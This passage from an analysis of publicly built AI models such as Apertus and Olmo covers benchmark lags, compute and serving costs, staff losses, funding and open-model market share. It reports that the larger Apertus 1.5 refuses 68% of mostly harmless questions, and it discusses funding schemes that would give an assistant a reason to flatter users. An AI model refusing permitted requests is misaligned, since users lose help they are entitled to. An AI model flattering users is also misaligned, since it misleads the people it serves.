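Apertus has improved a great deal since version 1.0, which scored 27.8% on the same mathematics test and 46.6% on programming. But Llama 3.3, a model of the same size released in December 2024, still beats Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests that Xu and colleagues report. Apertus is therefore at least 19 months behind the best downloadable models of its size, and further behind the closed ones.

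Olmo came closer. Ettinger and colleagues compared the thinking version of Olmo 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen 3, which also has 32 billion parameters. Olmo did better on 7 of 16 tests, including a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%), and worse on others, including graduate-level science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). Qwen 3 was released in April 2025 and Olmo 3.1 in December, so Ai2 was about eight months behind a good open-weight model of the same size. Alibaba had larger models by then, and Alibaba and Google have since released stronger models of about this size. Ai2 has not released a successor to Olmo 3.1's main models.

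Small differences between such scores mean little. K2-V2 followed instructions correctly 31.1% of the time in the Swiss test but 85.3% in Ai2's, probably because the two teams ran it with different settings. Each team also tested its own model, though both published their methods. The gap between Apertus and Gemma is much too large and consistent to result from how the tests were run.

### Whether better methods could close the gap

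A model's quality depends on the training method as well as the amount of computing power. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus 1.0 took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, which is at most about 15 times as many. This gap is far smaller than the gap in spending. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic improvements make training about six times more efficient each year.

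These figures allow a rough calculation of how far behind a public builder would be. Suppose a leading company uses *R* times as much computing power to train its model, and the public builder learns the company's methods *D* years late. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, the public builder matches today's leading model after about

*D* + ln(*R*)/ln(6) years

If *R* is 15 and the public builder learns the methods without delay, the lag is a year and a half. With a six-month delay, it is two years, which matches Magnolfi's estimate, though that could easily be a coincidence. Doubling the builder's computing power would shorten the lag by less than five months, while learning the methods six months sooner would shorten it by six. By this estimate, a government with a modest budget should worry as much about access to knowledge as about the number of chips.

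Olmo gives the calculation some support. Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3, which takes about a sixth of the computing power for models of equal size. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, Olmo should have taken twelve months to catch up, but it took about eight.

The formula has several limits. Ten to the 26th is a ceiling, and Kaplan's statement covers most but not all Claude models. The sixfold rate is an outside estimate based on test scores. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. The big companies' spending therefore still gives them a lead, since they find many of the methods first and can keep them secret. Even if the lag stays at 18 months, that is a long time in this industry.

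### Where public builders get methods and data

Companies publish many of their methods and tools. The Apertus team trained its models with a modified version of Nvidia's free software, and its reinforcement learning experiments used a technique from DeepSeek. Open builders also learn from one another. Valentina Pyatkin, for example, worked on both Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Because Ai2 publishes its data, intermediate model versions and training logs, other laboratories don't have to pay to repeat its experiments, as they would with a closed company's.

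Public builders also train their models on the output of companies' models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter article by one of the model's developers, Ai2 "distilled" its main versions from leading open and closed models, meaning that it trained them on those models' answers. This probably helped Olmo catch up with Qwen 3 so cheaply, so a public builder can stay close behind the companies only while they keep releasing models it may copy from. A closed company can forbid distillation in its terms of use.

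The Apertus team could have reduced this dependence but chose not to. In the last stage of training for the smaller model, a judge model reads each answer and explains how it could better follow the Swiss AI Charter. Xu and colleagues tried two judges, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus itself. The model trained with Apertus as judge followed the charter more closely, winning 73.2% of comparisons, while the one trained with Qwen won 67.4%. But using Apertus lowered mathematics scores by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. Ranking models by the usual tests can therefore lead a builder to choose one that follows the builder's own values less closely.

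The Apertus team skipped this stage for the larger model because early attempts had made it worse at mathematics. After the release, the team found that an inconsistent software setting had caused the problem. A company could fix such a mistake in its next release a few weeks later, but the next major version of Apertus is due in 2027.

Legal and ethical limits on data may also hold public builders back. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that a truly open developer has to do without some data, and that this affects performance. But Olmo and K2-V2 are also fully open and beat Apertus on most tests, so openness alone does not explain Apertus's scores. Other possible causes are its stricter treatment of websites that refuse AI crawlers and the large share of its training spent on languages other than English.

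### Keeping the people who know how

Lockwood's warning about staff looks stronger after Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with technology giants was the best use of donors' money.

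Microsoft soon hired Farhadi, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead the Olmo project. GeekWire found that by May Microsoft had hired at least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the Olmo team. Six of them were among the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3. Ai2 has kept other senior researchers, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned.

Ai2's main funder is a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the foundation is replacing its general yearly grant with funding for individual proposals and will probably favour practical uses of AI over new general models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that its own strategy was still taking shape.

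Ai2's announcements between August and November 2026 fit that description. They cover climate models, satellite images, robotics and cancer research, as well as software for training large language models. This work may do more good than another chatbot, but a mixed market needs a rival that keeps competing, and Ai2 could stop without breaking any promise or running out of money.

Higher pay would help a public builder keep staff, but Farhadi also wanted bigger computers. So a laboratory that pays well but has few chips will still lose researchers like him.

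### Public computing power

Several governments now offer computing power to outside developers. The amounts differ enormously, and so do the terms.

Short allocations are enough to adapt a model but not to build one. EuroHPC, which runs the European Union's shared supercomputers, offers companies a fast-track allocation of up to 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months. That would cover about two-thirds of SEA-LION v3's training but less than 1% of Apertus 1.0's. Companies with larger projects can apply for more hours, for up to a year. By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine these computers with technical help for start-ups and researchers. It also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in early 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for them. Running at full capacity, one gigafactory could supply the GPU-hours for Apertus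 1.0's main training run in under three days.

Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the type used to train Apertus. Repeating the Apertus training run would occupy the whole machine for about 46 days, leaving no capacity for the researchers and small firms who share it. The British government has promised to expand its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030.

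India has gone furthest in giving one developer a large block of computing time. By late 2025 its national programme had more than 38,000 chips, which developers could rent for less than a dollar an hour. It allotted 4,096 of them to the start-up Sarvam for six months, which amounts to about three times the GPU-hours used in Apertus's main training run. South Korea gave public support to five teams, all led by companies, and planned to drop the weaker ones until two were left. Both countries will get models in their own languages, but profit-seeking companies will own them.

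American programmes are smaller. In 2023, a federal task force recommended giving the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot has run since January 2024. California passed a law in 2025 to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but it is still only a plan. A state consortium has until 1 January 2027 to propose how it should work, and the project depends on money from the legislature.

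When a public builder can use a shared computer can matter as much as how much computing time it gets. The Apertus team shares a Swiss supercomputer with many scientific projects, and for about two weeks it could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed the entire machine. Ibrahim reports that people in Switzerland also dispute how much of the country's public computing power Apertus should get. A company with its own data centre can settle such disputes on the basis of profit, but a public centre has to choose between a chatbot and, say, weather research.

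### Dependence on the companies that public AI is meant to counter

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations critical of the technology industry, objected to the NAIRR before it existed. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), they argued that the government would probably rent the computing power from the few companies that already dominated the field. More researchers would then have access to AI, but the companies would gain a large public customer and a new generation of users trained on their systems.

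The pilot confirmed part of this, since Nvidia and Microsoft were among its largest contributors. Ai2's main public project has a similar structure. Nvidia provides $77 million of its $152 million in funding, and the National Science Foundation provides the rest. The project runs on Nvidia's chips in a cluster that a private cloud company manages.

The risk of depending on a supplier varies with what it sells. Microsoft and Google rent out computing but also run their own assistants, so they could lose business to a good public one and might one day charge it more or offer it less. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and gains when more organisations train models. It has little reason to want a public assistant to fail, or to care whether the assistant mentions a memory upgrade, though it could still raise its prices or serve bigger customers first. A public body that owns its data centre,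 as in Switzerland, avoids depending on a cloud company but still depends on a chip supplier. It also remains exposed to American export controls on advanced chips, as Europe's gigafactories would be if they bought the same chips.

### How good is good enough

Imanol Schlag, one of the leads of the Apertus project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its builders want a foundation that other organisations can adapt, and the model is already good enough for some jobs.

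Translation is the best example. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a regional form of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 averaged 77, up from 52 for version 1.0. The larger EuroLLM averaged 3.5, and a model from Mistral scored zero. Raters preferred EuroLLM for Dutch, by 85 to 74, and found Apertus's Bernese German poor, at 34. The raters were the researchers and people they knew, but that would not easily explain such a large difference for Sursilvan. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate official documents, which often contain personal details it does not want to send abroad.

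Answering citizens' questions is harder. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus 1.5 in ZüriCityGPT, its search assistant for the city, which normally uses the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (Liip, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Liip told Ibrahim that the new version follows instructions better and more often admits when it lacks information. But Apertus still adds claims unsupported by the city's documents more often than commercial models do, and Liip has not yet used it for clients.

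Advice about a slow laptop requires facts about that particular machine. When Xu and colleagues asked the larger Apertus 1.5 short factual questions, it answered 23% correctly, gave false answers to 60% and declined the rest. Version 1.0 did slightly better, with 27% correct and 54% false. If a public assistant invented a memory slot, its advice would be useless to the woman who asked, even if its provider had no motive to mislead her. In the earlier example of the biased sellers, an entrant had to be right more often than the buyer would be without advice, and Apertus on its own might well fail that test. A search tool that found the laptop's manual would help a lot, provided the model kept to the manual's contents, but Liip noticed that it was weak at this.

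The larger Apertus 1.5 model can also be too cautious. It refused 68% of a set of questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, up from 3% before the later stages of training. Some of those questions do deserve a refusal, but an assistant that won't explain how to kill a frozen program is likely to lose users.

Artificialy finds that Apertus trails other open-weight models on tasks with many steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Companies are building shopping agents around such tasks, so a public rival that cannot do them will put little competitive pressure on those agents.

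A model can also be valuable because its owner controls it. Antoine Bosselut, another of the project's leads, told Swissinfo that without a model like Apertus, Switzerland would have no say over the future of AI in the country, because foreign companies could cut off access overnight. If they did, a model two years behind would be much better than none. Researchers studying how training data shape a model's answers also need a fully open model, and its age matters less to them.

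For a public body that mainly wants good answers, adapting a company's open-weight model is usually better value than training its own. Google's Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model but answers factual questions better, even about Switzerland. If SEA-LION v3 is a guide, adapting a model costs around $150,000, about one-eightieth of what it cost to train Apertus 1.0. A town library could share that cost with a few dozen others, but it would need to spend some of the savings checking what advice the company had trained into the model.

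## Who uses these models, and who pays to run them?

The builders of an open model can count its downloads but not how many people use it. Ibrahim reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026. A single download might have been for a student's abandoned experiment or for a service that supplies translations to a whole canton. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leads, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that the team cannot fully track use because the model is open source.

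### Who uses Apertus

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments of the model and more than 100 derivative versions. Most of the known users are institutions. The canton of Ticino runs its Apertus translation tool on its own hardware and first tested it with about 100 employees who need translations every day, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is piloting the model, and the University of Göttingen in Germany also uses it. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to prepare local political news for a newsletter.

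Members of the public can try Apertus through the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that runs models from public builders. The notes of Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025) give 1,534 active users across all its models, but call the number unreliable. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues later report "thousands of active users daily" in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*. They work for Public AI and two of its suppliers, so they have a reason to present the service as a success. Even if the service reached a different 10,000 people every day, or 70,000 a week, ChatGPT's weekly audience would be about 17,000 times as large. Apertus is also available through other services, so its full audience is larger by an unknown amount.

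Some early users called Apertus "unusable", and a volunteer at the November meeting said that people at public events sometimes laughed at it. She said most people she had talked to had never heard of Public AI. In Liip's tests, the model was not the only cause of a wrong answer about Zurich's population, because the search software had also failed to pick the latest source.

A public assistant could put pressure on companies even with few users, but only if people know it exists and it has the computing capacity to serve those who might switch, which four million downloads do not provide.

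### From a released model to a service

A released model is a set of files. To turn it into an assistant, somebody has to load it onto powerful computers, keep them running day and night and build a website where people can use it. Research laboratories usually stop before this stage. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock.

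According to Jourdan and colleagues, Public AI's website first checks who the user is, and a router then sends the user's question to a computer with spare capacity. The smaller Apertus model can run on ordinary Intel processors, while the larger one needs specialised chips. Amazon's filtering software checks each request for prohibited topics, and other systems store the conversation. Public AI also had to wait for software that could run the models, because popular free programs such as vLLM could not handle Apertus's design until a few weeks before Apertus was released.

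Public AI offers the service for free through a chat website and an API for developers. Besides Apertus, it has hosted SEA-LION, EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. It lets communities help write the instructions that precede each conversation, with separate versions for Switzerland and Singapore. By default, it does not use conversations for training.

Public AI says its computers come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Intel, the cloud companies Exoscale and CUDO Compute, and public computing centres in Germany and Australia. Its money comes from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, according to its *About us* page. The published details include the cost of one part of the launch but not the total budget.

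For Apertus's first three months, Public AI planned to use 24 chips in an AWS data centre in Zurich. Jourdan (*Behind the scenes*, 2026) values this at about $124,000 in computing credits and gives a target of 2,500 simultaneous users. That is roughly $500,000 a year. If one user in a hundred is online at any moment, the service could reach 250,000 people for about $2 each per year. On the same assumption, serving a country of nine million would cost about $18 million a year, more than the final training run of Apertus 1.0 cost.

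This estimate could be too high or too low. The credits lasted much longer than expected, partly because of more efficient use of the chips, and other partners handled a significant share of the traffic. But 2,500 was a target based on the launch of Meta's Llama 3, and models that reason at length or carry out tasks need far more computing power per request. The main difference from training is that the cost of running a model recurs every year and grows as more people use the model.

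Donated computing also brings back some dependence on profit-seeking companies. AWS belongs to Amazon, which sells laptops and so could benefit from some of a model's answers. There is no sign that Amazon has influenced any answer, and Public AI can send traffic to other partners. But conversations that ran in Zurich carried a line crediting AWS.

### Learning from users

Because other organisations run Apertus, its builders see little of how people use it. Their arrangement with Proton is meant to help by letting users of its assistant, Lumo, select Apertus 1.5 and choose to send feedback to the researchers. Chats otherwise stay private, and encryption prevents even Proton from reading stored conversations. Imanol Schlag told Netzwoche that feedback from real use was the one thing open models had lacked.

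The amount of feedback matters because improvements are often small. If 80% of users approve of one version's answers and 82% approve of another's, a builder needs about 6,000 ratings of each version to detect the difference reliably. By November 2025, Public AI had collected about 2,800 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in total. It was also testing a button that lets users add a whole conversation to a public dataset and decide how much personal information to include.

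Written comments and donated conversations can be more useful than ratings because they show what went wrong. A Romansh speaker, for example, can correct a mistranslation that no standard test covers. But people who choose a privacy-focused assistant and volunteer feedback may want different things from everyone else, and they can report only the faults they notice. Someone with a slow laptop would probably give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer that left out the memory upgrade they needed. To catch such omissions, the provider would need experts to review a sample of answers, which costs more than a feedback button.

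### Free software for running models at home

People who run a model on their own computer do not need anyone to donate servers. Many rely on llama.cpp, a free program that the developer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. It made Meta's first Llama models usable on ordinary computers by compressing their parameters. Other popular programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, are built on it.

In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 changes accepted into llama.cpp in its first three years. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the program's core team took over more of the work. Gerganov had founded a small company, ggml.ai, to support the program, with funding from two technology investors. The funding kept the work going for a while but did not lead to lasting income,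 and in February 2026 Gerganov and his core team became employees of Hugging Face.

The program remains free, and its licence allows anyone to make an independent version. Hugging Face's influence comes from connecting the steps around the program. People find models on its website, convert them with tools that follow its conventions, and load them through a feature that points back to the website. Lee and colleagues are concerned that an alternative to large cloud companies now depends on another company's continued goodwill, though they do not show that Hugging Face has misused this position.

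Chipmakers have influence too. By 2026, Nvidia was making about half the changes to a part of llama.cpp that is supposed to work with every manufacturer's graphics chips, and one of its additions worked only on Nvidia chips. The companies that release models seldom help make them run. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical owner had contributed none of them. Public models need this work too. Jaggi expects the next major Apertus model to have a new design, and somebody will have to adapt the software for it.

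Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this maintenance, modelled on a US National Science Foundation programme for open-source software. Ten maintainers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about a sixth of the cost of the final training run of Apertus 1.0. They could review changes, support models that no company has a reason to support, and keep the program working on older or less common chips. With such funding, the team would not have needed to join a larger company to get paid. But this funding would not change where people look for models, so Lee and colleagues also want US regulators to study the dependence on Hugging Face's formats and to require developers of large models to supply working software with them.

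### Why cheaper models do not win more use

Open models are usually cheap to rent because any company can host them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that 16 companies compete to host DeepSeek-V3, while the closed model GPT-5 is available from OpenAI and Microsoft. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. They cover May to September 2025, with prices from that summer.

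| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens processed | 21% | 79% |
| Share of revenue | 4% | 96% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Score on hard science questions, relative to closed models | 90% | 100% |

The gap in quality was also closing. In early 2024, the best open model took 27 weeks to match the best closed one on the science questions, but by early 2025 it took 13. Some open models were both better and cheaper. One version of Qwen beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more. After accounting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimate that open models got 63% to 88% less use than similar closed ones.

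They could not determine the cause, but suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models. Some firms may also save too little to justify switching. A firm that processes ten million tokens a month would pay $18.60 at the average closed price and $2.30 at the average open one. The $16 difference would not pay for an hour of an engineer's time to test the new model. Test scores may also miss qualities that matter at work, such as whether a model keeps to the documents it is given. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured ability, and that models differ in ways beyond overall quality.

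Nagle and Yue calculate that switching to better and cheaper open models would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. The estimate is uncertain because OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less, and the calculation assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. Customers could also have saved some of this money by choosing a cheaper closed model, as Liip did when it picked the smallest model in OpenAI's latest family.

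OpenRouter once described open models' share of about 30% as an "equilibrium", according to whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, but by mid-2026 the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* attributes more than half of all use on the service to Chinese open models, and says this is because developers now buy just enough quality for each task. If 2025's average prices still held, a 69.1% share of tokens would bring in about 22% of revenue, so closed models could still earn most of the money.

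Low prices can win over developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. Ordinary users are harder to attract because most of them pay nothing for ChatGPT, so a public assistant cannot undercut it. The growth on OpenRouter also went mainly to Chinese companies rather than to public builders. Paid access to a public model is not always cheap, either. In October 2026, the German company Gosign charged about €1.44 per million tokens for the larger Apertus 1.0, several times the average price of open models in 2025. Its service includes legal guarantees for professions bound by secrecy, which may explain part of the difference.

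### Ways to pay

Taxes can keep an assistant free without advertisements, but its provider must persuade politicians to renew its budget. If they judge it by return visits, it has a reason to flatter its users. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, recommend public computing power for running models as well as training them, and would make renewed funding depend on regular reports of results. For an advice service, those results could include how often the model mentions the cheapest option in independent tests, which would be a better target than return visits.

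Procurement means a public body pays for a service it needs, as when a canton orders translations. The provider gets steady income and a customer who can write quality tests into the contract. But the customer may not be the person who relies on the answers, and a provider that depended on a welfare office's contract would have little reason to put claimants first. Contracts for office work also don't help people who use AI at home unless they help pay for a public version.

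Donations can start a service quickly. Current AI, founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to companies' AI. Contributors built its first chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. But donors often prefer to fund new projects rather than yearly running costs, and they may have commercial interests. Ai2 relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power, according to Schneier's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, and Google has its own assistant. A service can also depend on a company indirectly, through a charitable donor. Mozilla helps fund Public AI, and the company behind Mozilla's browser has earned most of its income from Google.

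Membership fees make the provider answer to people who use it. At roughly $2 per user a year, a $40 annual membership could cover 20 people. But people can use an open model without joining, and READ-COOP's fees cover only a small part of its costs. A provider that depends on members also needs them to renew, which again gives it a reason to favor answers that please them. If it gives members a better model or shorter waits, people who cannot pay get worse service.

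Paid hosting charges customers for the computing they use, so it brings back the commercial incentives of usage fees and subscriptions. Competition also limits what an honest host can earn from an open model, since another company can offer the same model without paying to train it. The fees may therefore cover the servers but leave little for building the next version.

Public AI expects to combine several of these sources. It wants long-term support from governments and institutions, and plans "Plus" and "Pro" versions that people could get by paying or perhaps by contributing data. In September 2025, it also listed "advertising subsidies" as a source of support and said it was refining an advertising-funded model. A fixed credit to a sponsor, like the line about AWS, gives the provider no reason to change its answers. Payment for clicks or sales would give it a reason, and Public AI's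 nonprofit status would not by itself prevent it from accepting such payment.
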